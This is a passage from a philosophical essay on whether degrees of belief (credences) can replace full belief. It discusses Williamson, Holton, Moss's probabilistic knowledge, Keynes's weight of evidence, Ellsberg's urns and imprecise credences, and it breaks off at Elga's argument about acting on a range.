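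W. V. Quine made a proposal of this kind about knowledge in *Quiddities* (1987), where he compared "know" with "big". He held that someone knows a thing only if it is true and they believe it fairly firmly, but that asking exactly how firmly is like asking exactly how large a thing must be to count as big. He was content to keep "know" for everyday use, but for scientific and philosophical purposes he recommended giving it up and speaking separately of its ingredients, such as whether a belief is true and how firmly someone holds it.

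This still leaves belief in place, but Richard Jeffrey went further in 1970. He followed Ramsey in defining degrees of belief by their part in people's choices, and wrote that "Ramsey sucked the marrow out of the ordinary notion" (quoted in Moon 2017, *Beliefs Do Not Come in Degrees*). He meant that credence already contains whatever was useful in the idea of belief. According to *Character Matching and the Locke Pocket of Belief* (Wheeler 2014), Jeffrey objected that full belief throws away good information. Someone who says only that they believe a claim does not reveal whether their credence is 0.96 or 0.9999.

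Sometimes the lost information would have made no difference. In Wheeler's example, a man drinks in the dark from one of two bottles of poison, A or B. A doctor can let him rest or pump his stomach, and values the results as follows.

| | He drank A | He drank B |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 1 | 0.1 |
| Pump | 0 | 0.9 |

If *p* is the probability that he drank A, rest is worth *p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) on average and pumping is worth 0.9(1 − *p*), so rest is better whenever *p* is above about 0.44. Once the man says that A is more likely than B, the doctor can conclude that rest is best and has no reason to ask for an exact figure. But the exact figure might matter if a third treatment became available.

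The best-known argument for replacing beliefs with credences is the Bayesian challenge, which Jackson credits to Mark Kaplan. If people have both, and acting on their beliefs would lead to the same choices as acting on their credences, the beliefs are superfluous. If it would lead to different choices, people should follow their credences, which reflect small differences in probability that beliefs leave out.

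A case in Jackson's *On the Independence of Belief and Credence* supports the second half of this dilemma. A bus hits someone, and a witness who is right 85% of the time says it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. You then learn that the company ran only 5% of the buses in that part of town that day. The odds that the bus was theirs are 5:95 multiplied by 85:15, which gives a probability of about 23%. Martin Smith holds that you may go on believing the witness, because the statistic is not about this particular bus. But if you bet on that belief at even odds, you could expect to lose about three times out of four, so for betting, at least, the credence is the better guide.

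The first half of the argument is weaker, because a shortcut that leads to the same choices is still useful if the full calculation is too long for anyone to carry out. Defenders of full belief have therefore looked for tasks that people cannot do, at least in practice, with credences alone.

### Premises for reasoning

A detective who believes that the gardener or the cook helped a thief, and then learns that the gardener did not, can conclude that the cook did. Williamson points out that degrees of confidence allow no equally simple step. Suppose the detective is 80% confident that at least one of them helped and 80% confident that the gardener did not. Her confidence that the cook helped should be 60% if the two would never have helped together, and 80% if the gardener would never have helped without the cook. To work out the figure, she also needs a probability that both helped.

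A full set of credences for *n* yes-or-no claims includes a probability for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, so it grows quickly as claims are added. Ten claims have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have 1,048,576. Someone who fully believes fifteen of the twenty claims can ignore every combination in which any of those fifteen is false, which leaves 32.

A defender of credences can reply that nobody needs the whole table. If the twenty claims are independent, twenty numbers determine the rest, and people can often treat claims as independent without going far wrong. They can also treat a very probable claim as true during a calculation without believing it. Williamson himself mentions engineers, who calculate with Newton's mechanics though they know it is strictly false. He says they do this because they believe it is a good enough approximation, but a high credence that it is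 good enough seems to work just as well.

Reasoning from premises requires people to treat some things as simply true for a time, but it does not require a lasting state of full belief. In *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (Clarke and Staffel 2022), an exchange between the two, Staffel argues that nobody can treat a claim as true and as uncertain at once, so these must be two different states. She suggests representing treating a claim as true as a credence of 1 that lasts only for the context in which someone is reasoning. On this account, credences can serve the function of belief, but only by temporarily becoming all-or-nothing.

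### Settling a question

Believing an answer also seems to settle a question in a way that being confident of it does not. Lottie has a credence of 0.9999 that her one ticket in 10,000 will lose, but it still makes sense for her to look up the result.

Credences can explain this if we compare the cost of checking with the benefit. If the prize is £100,000, Lottie's 0.0001 chance of having won makes checking the results worth £10 on average. Suppose a historian is 95% confident of a date, that correcting it after printing would cost £100, and that a trip to the archive to check it would cost £10. The expected cost of not checking is 0.05 × £100 = £5, so she should not go. If she were only 80% confident, the expected cost would be £20, and she should go.

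Many questions, such as whether Neanderthals talked, have no such costs, but accuracy can take the place of money. For someone with a credence of *p*, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and about 0.05 at 0.95. Finding out the answer would remove all of this error, so there is less to gain from further inquiry as confidence rises, but there is always something to gain short of certainty.

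These calculations also take time, and someone who repeated them with every new piece of evidence would get little else done. Richard Holton compares beliefs to plans. A family that agrees in the morning who will collect the children can stop thinking about it. Renegotiating by phone all day would give them more flexibility but also more chances to get muddled. Holton thinks belief is useful partly because it resists reconsideration. A person with only credences could adopt a rule of thumb, such as reopening a question only if new evidence might bring their credence below 0.9. But someone who follows that rule and relies on the answer in the meantime is hard to distinguish from someone who believes it.

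People do not always need even high confidence to settle on something to work with, though. Jackson cites Patrick Maher's observation that, because scientists have often had to revise major theories, it is reasonable to give the best current one a low probability of being exactly right and still "accept" it. A physicist who accepts a theory in this sense may build on it without believing it.

### Praise and blame

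Lara Buchak, who devised the example of the stolen phone, argues that people base blame on beliefs rather than high credences. Someone who is 91% confident that Jake took the phone does not blame Jake at 91% strength and Barbara at 9%.

One could reply that blaming is a decision, and that people should blame someone when their credence is high enough to justify the risk of blaming an innocent person. But a threshold works no better for blame than for belief, since a witness's report still seems a better basis than an equally strong statistic. The rule therefore has to include the kind of evidence as well. For example, it could permit blame only if credence is high and rests on evidence about that person in particular. This rule doesn't involve belief, so it counts against the claim that blame *requires* belief. It also shows that a bare number would be a poor replacement for "I believe he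 did it", which normally implies that the speaker has the right kind of evidence.

### Evidence to update on

Bayes' rule does not determine what a person's evidence is. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson argues that a person's evidence is exactly what they know.

He supports this with an example. Suppose you watch a film of somebody drawing balls from a bag and putting each one back. You have seen twenty draws, all red. You reasonably believe that the next draw, which you have not seen yet, was red too. It was, so your belief is justified and true. Now take two false hypotheses. The first is that the first twenty draws were red and the twenty-first was black. The second is that the first draw was black and the next twenty were red. Your evidence seems to rule out only the second hypothesis. If every justified true belief counted as evidence, your evidence would rule out the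 first as well. Knowledge, which here covers only the draws you have seen, therefore fits the role of evidence better than justified true belief does.

If Williamson is right, probability cannot replace knowledge.

1. How probable a hypothesis is on someone's evidence is how probable it is given everything in that evidence.
2. A person's evidence is everything they know.
3. So the probability of a hypothesis on someone's evidence depends on what they know.

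A researcher who says the Kebara hyoid makes it 75% likely that Neanderthals talked takes for granted that the bone came from a Neanderthal and that the scans show its inner structure correctly. The 75% is relative to facts like these, so if nobody knew anything, there would be no evidence to base it on.

The argument is about how probable a claim is on the evidence, whereas credences are states of mind that people could have even if they knew nothing. This difference does little to help the proposal to report credences, because that proposal is attractive only if people's credences respond to their evidence.

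A stronger reply appeals to Jeffrey's rule, which lets someone update on a blurred scan while only 80% confident of what it shows. But something has to justify the 80%. If the person bases it on further evidence, we have to ask again what makes that evidence. If looking at the scan simply caused the person to be 80% confident, it is unclear why 80% is a better response than 20%. A defender could answer that some people judge blurred scans better than others, and that sharper scans would show who they are. So there may be a way to distinguish good responses to experience from bad ones without using the word "knowledge", although anyone who checks the judgments this way will have to treat what the sharper scans show as evidence.

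Williamson's thesis also faces difficulties. It gives whatever a person knows a probability of 1 on their evidence, so if Bob knows that the bank will be open, he seems to have reason to bet everything he owns on it. Williamson denies that probability on the evidence guides betting in this way. He also allows that probability to fall from 1 if a person stops knowing something, which could not happen if they updated only by Bayes' rule. People who find these answers strained can reject his definition of evidence and still accept that some claims must serve as evidence and others do not. Wheeler makes the related point that before people can spread credence over a list of hypotheses, they have to decide what is on the list, which is a yes-or-no judgment. He therefore calls completely replacing full belief with probability a "non-starter".

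### Whether people have credences at all

The opposite challenge is that people should give up credences. Holton accepts that people have full beliefs about probabilities, such as the belief that there is a 40% chance of rain, but he denies that they also have a belief in rain that is 40% strong. He notes that English speakers say "I believe there is a 40% chance that it will rain" and never "I believe to the 40% level that it will rain".

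His main evidence comes from how people handle probability problems. Suppose that 1% of women who attend a screening have breast cancer, and that the test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who do not. By Bayes' rule, a woman who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having cancer. In one survey of experienced physicians, fewer than one in ten solved a problem of this type. About half solved it when the researchers stated it in whole numbers: out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of them test positive, as do 89 of the 990 without cancer. The chance is then 9 out of 98.

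Holton argues that people who reason with credences should find the first version easier, because its percentages are the quantities that Bayes' rule needs. People do better with the second because they are doing arithmetic about women and test results, as we would expect if the probabilities are part of *what* they believe. This is some evidence about problems stated in numbers, but it less clearly bears on ordinary confidence, such as confidence that a friend will arrive on time, which nobody works out from percentages.

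Another experiment Holton describes is closer to everyday thinking. Participants read a story in which someone glimpses an animal that is probably a dog, and estimated how likely the animal was to chew slippers. They remembered the "probably", but their estimates were about the same as those of people who had read that the animal *was* a dog. If they had been reasoning with credences, the chance that it was some other animal should have affected their estimates.

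Holton allows for a state between being sure and having no belief at all, which he calls partial belief. Suppose somebody hears rumours about a trusted friend and stops confiding in him, but does not confront him. This person is taking two possibilities seriously. Holton thinks they can do so without any view about which is more probable, let alone by how much.

Williamson adds that the everyday word "confidence" does not mean credence either. Before a race, someone might say that horse number 7 has the best chance but that they have no confidence it will win. They clearly do not mean that their credence is 0.

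A common answer to such doubts is that probabilities are only a model. Staffel quotes Michael Titelbaum's comparison with temperature, which physicists measure in degrees even though the molecules of a gas have no numbers attached to them. This answers the complaint that nobody has numbers in their head, but it does not fully answer Holton, who doubts that people have any state that behaves even roughly as the model predicts.

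In *Credence*, Moon and Jackson keep credences but treat them as a kind of belief, with the degree as part of what is believed. The usual objection, which Jackson attributes to Keith Frankish, is that dogs and small children seem more confident of some things than of others but do not have the concept of probability. If credences are beliefs about probability, either dogs and small children have a simple version of the concept or their confidence is something other than credence.

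A researcher without credences can still report a degree of confidence. She can believe, and say, that the evidence makes it about 80% likely that Neanderthals talked. But her report then expresses a full belief, so it cannot show that we can do without full belief.

### Degrees of belief and feelings of confidence

Moon agrees that confidence comes in degrees but denies that belief does.

1. If an attitude comes in degrees, people can have much or little of it, as they can have much hope or little confidence.
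2. Nobody has much or little *belief* that it will rain.
3. So belief does not come in degrees.

People hold some beliefs more firmly than others, but Moon argues that firmness can come in degrees even if belief itself does not. Similarly, someone can see a panda more or less clearly, but they either see it or do not. Moon considers a belief firm if the person would not easily give it up.

Clarke grants that the ordinary notion of belief has no degrees, but denies that this rules out degrees of belief in a technical sense. He imagines a country that replaces all-or-nothing marriage with degrees of matrimony, where couples share income and legal rights in proportion to their commitment and traditional marriage is the highest degree. He argues that Ramsey did the same for belief when he defined its degree by how far a person is prepared to act on it. Moon does not object to technical definitions,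 so his argument does little to undermine reporting credences, but it does count against assuming that "I believe it" is a vague way of stating a credence.

*Doxastic Gradualism Without Credences* is more radical and treats confidence as a feeling. It argues that this feeling and beliefs about probabilities are together enough to explain why people seem to believe some things more strongly than others, so credences are not needed as a third kind of state. The proposal fits a finding in *I hear you feel confident* that people track others' confidence much as they track emotions, but track others' beliefs as representations without any feeling. However, people may picture one another's minds inaccurately.

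Ramsey had already objected to equating degrees of belief with feelings. He wrote that the beliefs people hold most strongly often come with practically no feeling, because nobody feels strongly about what they take for granted. A defender could reply that the feeling appears only when somebody raises the question, but it would still be a doubtful basis for a numerical report, since it may grow with familiarity or repetition.

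### Knowing that something is likely

Sarah Moss argues in her book *Probabilistic Knowledge* that a credence can itself be knowledge, so we don't have to choose between the two. On her view, someone who has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain, and has it in the right way, knows that it is 40% likely to rain.

Her account starts with the content of beliefs, which philosophers usually take to be propositions. A proposition divides the ways the world could be into those that make it true and those that make it false. Easwaran (2018), in *Probabilistic Knowledge*, a review of the book, explains that Moss replaces propositions with probabilistic contents, which are sets of probability spaces. Each space consists of a range of possibilities and a way of assigning probabilities to them. The content "it is 40% likely to rain" is the set of all spaces that give rain a probability of 0.4, whatever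 probabilities they give to everything else. The content "rain is more likely than snow" contains every space that gives rain the higher probability. A person believes such a content if their own credences match one of the spaces in the set, even if they have never heard of probability spaces.

Having a credence is different from having a belief about chances. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and covers it. You know that it has landed, so the objective chance of heads is now either 0 or 1, but your credence in heads is still 0.5. For Moss, believing that heads is 50% likely is just having that credence. MacFarlane (2019), in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, stresses that on her view the belief isn't about chances, how often coins land heads, what the evidence supports, or anyone's state of mind.

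Moss applies the word "knowledge" to credences partly because luck can spoil them, as it spoiled Smith's belief about the coins in Jones's pocket. *From outside of ethics* (Smartt, 2019) retells Moss's example of Alice, who takes part in a psychology study and does not know that the researchers have injected her with adrenaline. When Alice meets her friend Bert, she notices her fluttering nerves and becomes highly confident that she finds him attractive. She probably does, and her credence is reasonable, but the flutter came from the injection. Moss explains what is wrong with Alice's credence by saying that it is not knowledge.

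The theory also has to cover ordinary claims to know something outright. Moss holds that, strictly speaking, these require credences that leave no possibility of error, so few of them would be strictly true. According to Easwaran, her solution is to treat such claims as loose speech. Someone who says that a meeting starts at three means close enough to three, and "she knows that the shop is open" likewise means that her credences are close enough to certainty for present purposes. This resembles Dretske's answer to Unger about empty warehouses, and it would explain why people become more reluctant to say "know" as the stakes rise.

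### Convicting on statistics

Moss's theory offers an explanation of why courts do not convict on statistics alone. In an old legal example, the organisers of a rodeo know that 60% of the audience climbed over the fence without paying. To win a civil case, they normally need to show only that their claim is more likely true than not. The statistic justifies a credence of 0.6 that Elwood, an arbitrary member of the audience, climbed the fence, but it seems wrong for a court to find against him on that basis.

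Moss proposes that legal proof requires a high enough credence that also amounts to knowledge. In a civil case the court must know that the defendant is more than 50% likely to be liable, and in a criminal case it must know that guilt is much more likely than that. The statistic justifies a credence of 0.6 that Elwood climbed the fence, but the court does not *know* that he is 60% likely to have done so, because it cannot rule out that he is an exception to the general pattern.

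A court cannot completely rule out that a witness is mistaken either, so why should a witness do better? According to Easwaran, Moss answers that whether someone knows a probabilistic content depends on which possibilities the context requires them to distinguish. Courts have a legal or moral duty to consider that a person may differ from the group they belong to. Nobody has such a duty towards birds, so if 90% of the birds that make a certain sound are yellow, you can know from the sound alone that a bird is yellow.

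This is plausible, but the duty now provides most of the explanation. Someone who thinks that credences are never knowledge could say that the evidence supports the same credence about Elwood as about a bird, but that fairness forbids courts to act on the credence about Elwood. Unlike this simpler account, Moss's theory connects the duty to what a court knows. For Easwaran, who is generally sympathetic, the theory's most troubling open question is how a context determines which possibilities people must distinguish.

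MacFarlane has a similar worry. After someone rolls a fair die, the sentence "If it landed on 1, 2 or 3, it probably landed on an odd number" seems plainly right. But if the context can divide the possibilities into the six faces, Moss's theory allows a reading on which you should reject the sentence, because one of the faces is 2, which is even. MacFarlane finds it hard to interpret the sentence this way, even with prompting.

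### Whether a credence can be true

The most serious objection is that only truths can be known, and it is hard to see what would make a credence true. The covered coin landed either heads or tails, and neither result seems to make it true that heads is 50% likely.

1. Either the coin landed heads or it landed tails.
2. If it landed heads, it is not 50% likely that it landed heads.
3. If it landed tails, it is not 50% likely that it landed heads.
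4. So it is not 50% likely that it landed heads.

Moss replies that the argument is invalid. You are certain that the coin landed heads or tails, but you are not certain of heads and not certain of tails, and the argument needs one of these certainties. MacFarlane accepts this reply but thinks a difficulty remains. Suppose you now know that heads is 50% likely. When you lift the cover, you will learn either that the coin certainly landed heads or that it certainly landed tails, and both are incompatible with heads being 50% likely. If everything known is true, you cannot consistently claim both that you know the first thing now and that you will know one of the others later.

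MacFarlane's own solution is to make truth relative, so that what you believe now is true relative to your present information and what you believe later is true relative to your later information. Moss rejects that. On her view, a credence of 0.5 in heads is true if and only if heads is 50% likely, and there is nothing more to say about what in the world makes it so. Smartt illustrates a problem with this view using two friends who both supposedly know that Amy is 60% likely to be in Amsterdam. If a wizard makes one of them all-knowing, she will deny that the other knows this. It would be odd if people could know some things only because they were ignorant of others.

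On another view, credences are more or less accurate but never true or false. *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be*, an unfinished critique of the book, argues for this with an example. Suppose somebody in Paris says it is 10% likely that James Bond is in London, and he is there. A listener in London can call the forecast inaccurate, but it would be odd to answer "No, it isn't", since the forecast allowed for his being there. This view is simpler, and the accuracy argument for the rules of probability also treats credences this way.

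Moss's examples still need explaining. Two people can both be 60% confident that Elwood climbed the fence, one because of the statistic and the other because a not very reliable witness saw him do it. Their credences are equally accurate whether or not he climbed it, yet a court would treat them differently. The number 0.6 alone therefore omits something the court needs, whether or not that something is knowledge.

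## The difference between even odds and ignorance

A credence of 0.5 can rest on excellent evidence or on none. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of a thousand tosses should have a credence close to 0.5 that it will land heads next time. Someone else is about to toss a badly bent coin for the first time. They expect the bend to favour one side but have no idea which, so 0.5 seems the natural credence for them too.

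A 50% credence that Neanderthals talked could come from a researcher who has found strong evidence on both sides, or from someone who first heard the question a minute ago. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several ways to record the difference. Some argue that a person with no evidence should not have a credence of 50%, or any other single number.

### Spreading confidence evenly

The person with the bent coin is following the principle of indifference, the rule of spreading credence evenly over the possibilities. As the Neanderthal example showed, the results depend on how we list the possibilities. We can't always avoid this problem by using the most detailed list, because continuous quantities don't have one.

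The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated this with a factory that makes cubes. Suppose you know only that the sides can be up to 2 cm long. How confident should you be that the next cube's sides will be no longer than 1 cm?

- The sides are between 0 and 2 cm long. Spreading confidence evenly over lengths gives 1/2.
- The faces have areas between 0 and 4 cm², and a side of 1 cm means a face of 1 cm². Spreading confidence evenly over areas gives 1/4.
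- The volumes are between 0 and 8 cm³, and a side of 1 cm means a volume of 1 cm³. Spreading confidence evenly over volumes gives 1/8.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions a real case from climate science. The longer ice stays in a cloud, the more slowly it falls, and spreading probability evenly over the possible times spreads it unevenly over the possible speeds.

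One reply is to spread confidence evenly over whichever quantity explains the others. If a worker sets the length of each cube on a dial, length may be the right choice. But someone who knows about the dial knows something about the factory, and the principle was supposed to work without such knowledge.

An even spread is sometimes clearly right. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, points out that you have very little evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but should be close to 50% confident that it was. He contrasts this with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. There is no symmetry to help you decide how confident to be that the next object will be toothpaste, and 18%, 54% and 91% all seem arbitrary. The question about Neanderthals is more like the bag than the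 births, because talking and not talking are not interchangeable the way odd and even numbers are.

### The weight of evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) used the term "weight" in *A Treatise on Probability* for the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but in his view it always adds weight. He suggested, as a metaphor, that weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and probability measures the difference.

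Keynes compared two urns of black and white balls. You know that one contains equal numbers of each colour, but you don't know the proportions in the other, where each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 in both cases, but the argument for that figure has more weight in the first.

On this account, a claim and its negation always have the same weight, because whatever is evidence about one is evidence about the other. Keynes also denied that a probability with more weight is more likely to be correct. If your evidence now supports a probability of 1/2, nothing you learn later will change the fact that this evidence supported 1/2.

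Weight is hard to measure. Keynes thought we can compare the weight of two bodies of evidence about the same claim when one includes everything in the other, but otherwise we often can't. The evidence about Neanderthal speech has more weight today than it had in 1970, but there may be no answer to whether the evidence from bones has more weight than the evidence from genomes.

New evidence also may not always add weight. When researchers learned that the first reconstruction of the Neanderthal throat rested on a faulty method, they knew more than before but had less basis for judging whether Neanderthals talked. Keynes could reply that they had lost only the appearance of evidence, but then weight depends on the quality of the evidence as well as the amount. Some official reports therefore grade the quality of the evidence separately from the likelihood of the claim.

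Keynes was unsure how much this mattered in practice. He thought it plausible that people should consider weight as well as probability when deciding what to do, but he found it hard to think of a clear example.

### Ellsberg's urns

Forty years later, Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which weight does seem to matter to people. In the best known, an urn contains 90 balls: 30 are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Somebody will draw one ball at random.

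| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | £100 | £0 | £0 |
| Bet 2 | £0 | £100 | £0 |
| Bet 3 | £100 | £0 | £100 |
| Bet 4 | £0 | £100 | £100 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. In each pair they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is 1/3 for bet 1 and 2/3 for bet 4. But no credences can explain both choices. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be someone's credences in red, black and yellow. If they prefer bet 1 because it is more likely to win, *r* is greater than *b*. If they prefer bet 4 for the same reason, *b* + *y* is greater than *r* + *y*, so *b* is greater than *r*.

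Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately and do not wish to change, so the choice is not careless. Leonard Savage chose the same way when Ellsberg tested him, although his own rules for rational choice rule it out.

The pattern might still be a mistake. People who offer bets often know something that the other side does not, so wariness of unknown odds is a good habit, and people may apply it where it doesn't belong. There is also a way to remove the disadvantage of an unknown urn. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, *k* of them red and the rest black, and you may bet on either colour. If you toss a fair coin to choose the colour, your chance of winning is

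½ × *k*/100 + ½ × (100 − *k*)/100 = ½,

whatever *k* is. Anyone who pays extra to bet on an urn with 50 balls of each colour is therefore paying for something they could have had for nothing. This argument works only when people can choose which side to bet on, which they often can't outside games. Some later experiments have also found the pattern to be rarer than Ellsberg's readers supposed. His urns are good evidence that many people treat known and unknown odds differently, but weaker evidence that they ought to when making a single bet.

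### A distribution over probabilities

One way to represent the difference between the tested coin and the bent coin is to spread confidence over each coin's possible chances of landing heads. Statisticians often do this with a family of curves called beta distributions. Beta(1,1) spreads confidence evenly over every chance from 0 to 1. Beta(50,50) concentrates about 95% of it between 0.4 and 0.6.

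The average of Beta(*a*, *b*) is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), so Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) both average 0.5. After each toss, Bayes' rule adds 1 to *a* if the coin landed heads and 1 to *b* if it landed tails. Three heads in three tosses turn Beta(1,1) into Beta(4,1) and Beta(50,50) into Beta(53,50).

| | Beta(1,1) | Beta(50,50) |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in heads on the first toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Credence in heads after three heads in three tosses | 4/5 = 0.80 | 53/103 ≈ 0.51 |
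| Credence, before any tosses, that the first two will both be heads | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | about 0.25 |

The value of a single bet on heads depends only on the average of the coin's possible chances of landing heads. Suppose that chance is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. A bet that pays £1 on heads is worth 20p in one case and 80p in the other, which averages to 50p, the same as for a fair coin. The spread matters when someone bets on several tosses, or can watch some before betting. A bet that pays £1 if the first two tosses both land heads is worth about 33p under Beta(1,1) and 25p under Beta(50,50), because a first head makes a second much more likely if the coin may be heavily biased.

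So a distribution represents both the current credence and how that credence will respond to evidence, but it cannot justify Ellsberg's choices, because each of his bets involves a single draw. It also faces the problem of the cubes. Beta(1,1) spreads confidence evenly over chances, and an even spread over the *squares* of the chances would give different results. Under Beta(1,1), someone who has seen *n* successes in *n* trials should have a credence of (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) in the next one. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used this rule to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. Keynes mocked the rule's "astonishing powers", including its exact answer to that question.

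A coin may have an unknown chance of landing heads, and a probability distribution can describe our uncertainty about that chance. There is no similar unknown chance that Neanderthals talked, because they either did or did not. A distribution for that question would have to describe uncertainty about something else, which could be the credence a researcher would reach after examining much better evidence.

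### Saying how firm a number is

Resilience is how little a credence would be expected to move with more evidence. Under Beta(1,1), one toss moves the credence in heads from 50% to 67% or 33%, a change of about 17 percentage points. Under Beta(50,50), the same toss moves it by half a point. A person can report this without describing the whole distribution by saying "50%, but a single toss would move me by 17 points".

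People can predict how far their credence will move, but they can't rationally predict that it will go up on balance. Suppose a researcher is 75% confident of a claim, and a planned study will either raise her confidence to 90% or lower it to 30%. If *q* is her credence that it will go up, then

90*q* + 30(100% − *q*) must average 75,

which requires a *q* of 75%. She expects a rise of 15 points three times out of four and a fall of 45 points otherwise, so these cancel out. If she thought a rise more likely than that, she should already be more than 75% confident. The average size of the movement is 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 45 = 22.5 points, and that is a reasonable measure of how firm her 75% is.

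This suggests that writers should give the most exact number they can and say separately how firm it is. People who are unsure of a figure often round it or replace it with a phrase such as "fairly unlikely". But rounding 12% to 10% makes any estimate that multiplies by it a sixth lower, and the reader still can't tell whether the writer spent a minute or a year on the question. Writing "12%, but another day's work would typically move it by 6 points" avoids both problems. The extra detail is worth adding only when the number matters.

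A statement of resilience has to specify which new evidence it means. If somebody has tossed a well-tested coin and covered it, more records of its past tosses would barely change your credence in heads, but lifting the cover would change it to 0 or 1. Specifying the evidence matters especially for questions that are hard to test. A researcher may expect her credence about Neanderthals to change little over the next ten years only because she expects few discoveries. It is more informative to say how much it would change if someone found ten more well-preserved throat bones.

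Resilience is also different from weight. We have no evidence about whether the number of Neanderthals who ever lived was odd or even, but a credence of 50% is very resilient because only an exact count would change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that resilience gives no reason to prefer a single bet on the tested coin. People who think that preference is rational have to depart further from ordinary probability.

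### A range instead of one number

An imprecise credence represents confidence as a range or set of probabilities. It suits people who can't complete the urn comparison that gave the researcher a credence of 0.8. Suppose she is clearly more confident that Neanderthals talked than that a ball drawn at random from 100 will be red if 50 are red, but clearly less confident if 95 are red. For numbers in between, she can't say which is more likely. The range from 0.5 to 0.95 represents her confidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, Keynes already held that not every probability has a numerical value.

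Being unable to compare how likely two things are is different from finding them equally likely. Suppose the researcher is exactly as confident that Neanderthals talked as she is of drawing a red ball from a mix that includes 75 red ones. Adding one red ball would then make the draw seem more likely to her than that Neanderthals talked. If she can't compare the two, one more ball doesn't change that. Representing her confidence as a range also lets her decline both sides of a bet. With a precise credence, she can never expect to lose on both sides, so at least one is always acceptable to her. A precise credence therefore makes it harder to represent someone who is withholding judgment or who refuses to give any probability.

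Advocates of imprecise credence usually prefer a set of probability assignments to a range, and compare the set to a committee whose members each have precise credences. For the bent coin, the members' credences in heads may cover everything from 0 to 1, and so may their credences in tails. But each member's credences in heads and tails add up to 1, and each member thinks one head is at least as likely as two heads in a row. The ranges alone leave out these connections.

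A set can also preserve disagreement by including both sides' credences, which an average would hide. The two colleagues who started from different odds reached 47% and 94%, and the average is about 70%, which neither of them accepts. A range can also follow from precise numbers. The detective's two credences of 80% limited her confidence in the cook's guilt only to between 60% and 80%.

One objection to using a range is that its ends look as arbitrary as a single number. If the evidence doesn't support exactly 0.75, it may not support a range that starts at exactly 0.5 either. One could represent doubts about the ends with a set of sets, but the same objection would apply again. The encyclopedia's answer is that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its use requires. That seems fair, since a range with rough ends still leaves out less than a single number does. But that principle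 also allows people to use a single number whenever it is good enough.

Ranges are also harder to score than single probabilities. A scoring method is strictly proper if people always expect a better score for reporting the range they really have than for reporting any other. Mathematicians have proved that no method that gives a range a single score can be strictly proper. Researchers have proposed weaker requirements but have not agreed on how to measure a range's accuracy.

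### Learning that widens the range

Imprecise credences can also respond strangely to evidence. In dilation, learning something widens a range. Roger White's example involves a fair coin and a claim you know nothing about. Suppose a club you have never heard of either won or lost its last match, and the claim is that it won. A friend who knows the result covers both faces of the coin. She writes the true result, "won" or "lost", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. She tosses the coin, and it lands with "won" facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

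1. Let *x* be your credence that the club won.
2. "Won" faces up with heads if the club won and the coin landed heads, which has a probability of *x*/2.
3. "Won" faces up with tails if the club lost and the coin landed tails, which has a probability of (1 − *x*)/2.
4. These add up to 1/2, so your credence in heads, given that "won" faces up, should be *x*/2 ÷ 1/2 = *x*.

If your credence that the club won is a range from 0 to 1, seeing "won" face up changes your credence in heads from exactly 0.5 to that whole range. Seeing "lost" has the same effect. So you know before you look that looking will leave you with no definite view about a fair coin, which seems absurd. White objects that if you know what your credence will be, you should have it already.

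Defenders reply that no member of the committee has made a mistake. If "won" faces up, someone who was sure that the club won should conclude that the coin landed heads, and someone who was sure it lost should conclude that the coin landed tails. The two outcomes also leave you with different sets, even though the range for heads is the same. Every member who thinks the club probably won will think the coin probably landed heads if "won" faces up, and probably landed tails if "lost" does. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that similar losses of opinion are rational on a considerably broader class of theories, so dilation is not peculiar to imprecise credences.

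These replies make dilation less mysterious, but the example still counts against using the width of a range to measure the weight of evidence, because the range grew when you learned something. Width also fails as a measure when evidence conflicts. If one witness says that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable witness says that it favours tails, you have more evidence than someone who has heard neither, but your range may also be wide.

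### Learning that never narrows it

Inertia is the opposite problem. Suppose the researcher begins in complete ignorance, with a range from 0 to 1, and then finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of the claim that Neanderthals talked. A committee member who started at odds of 1:1 moves to 1,000:1, but one who started at 1:1,000,000 moves only to 1:1,000. Unless the evidence is conclusive, some members began with enough doubt to remain unconvinced and others were almost certain from the start, so the range stays at 0 to 1.

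Evidence does change a narrower range. If the researcher starts with a range from 0.1 to 0.9 and multiplies the odds at each end by the 3.6 from the hyoid example, she gets a range from about 0.29 to 0.97. Much stronger evidence would bring both ends close to 1. Susanna Rinard concludes that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. But a range from 0.1 to 0.9 is not a neutral starting point, and anyone who uses it has to justify its ends.

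Another solution could be to remove committee members who considered the evidence extremely improbable before it arrived. This is similar to how people stop listening to forecasters who do badly, but it needs a rule for when to remove someone. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, suggests that the difficulty is not limited to complete ignorance. Seamus Bradley is more optimistic and argues that some imprecise models are better than precise ones at letting people learn while ignoring irrelevant differences in how a problem is described.

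### Acting on a range

People with precise credences can choose whichever option has the highest expected value. If someone has a range of credences instead, an option may have many expected values, so they need another rule. Elga argues that no such rule is satisfactory, and that perfectly rational people therefore have precise credences. He considers two bets on some claim, such as rain tomorrow.

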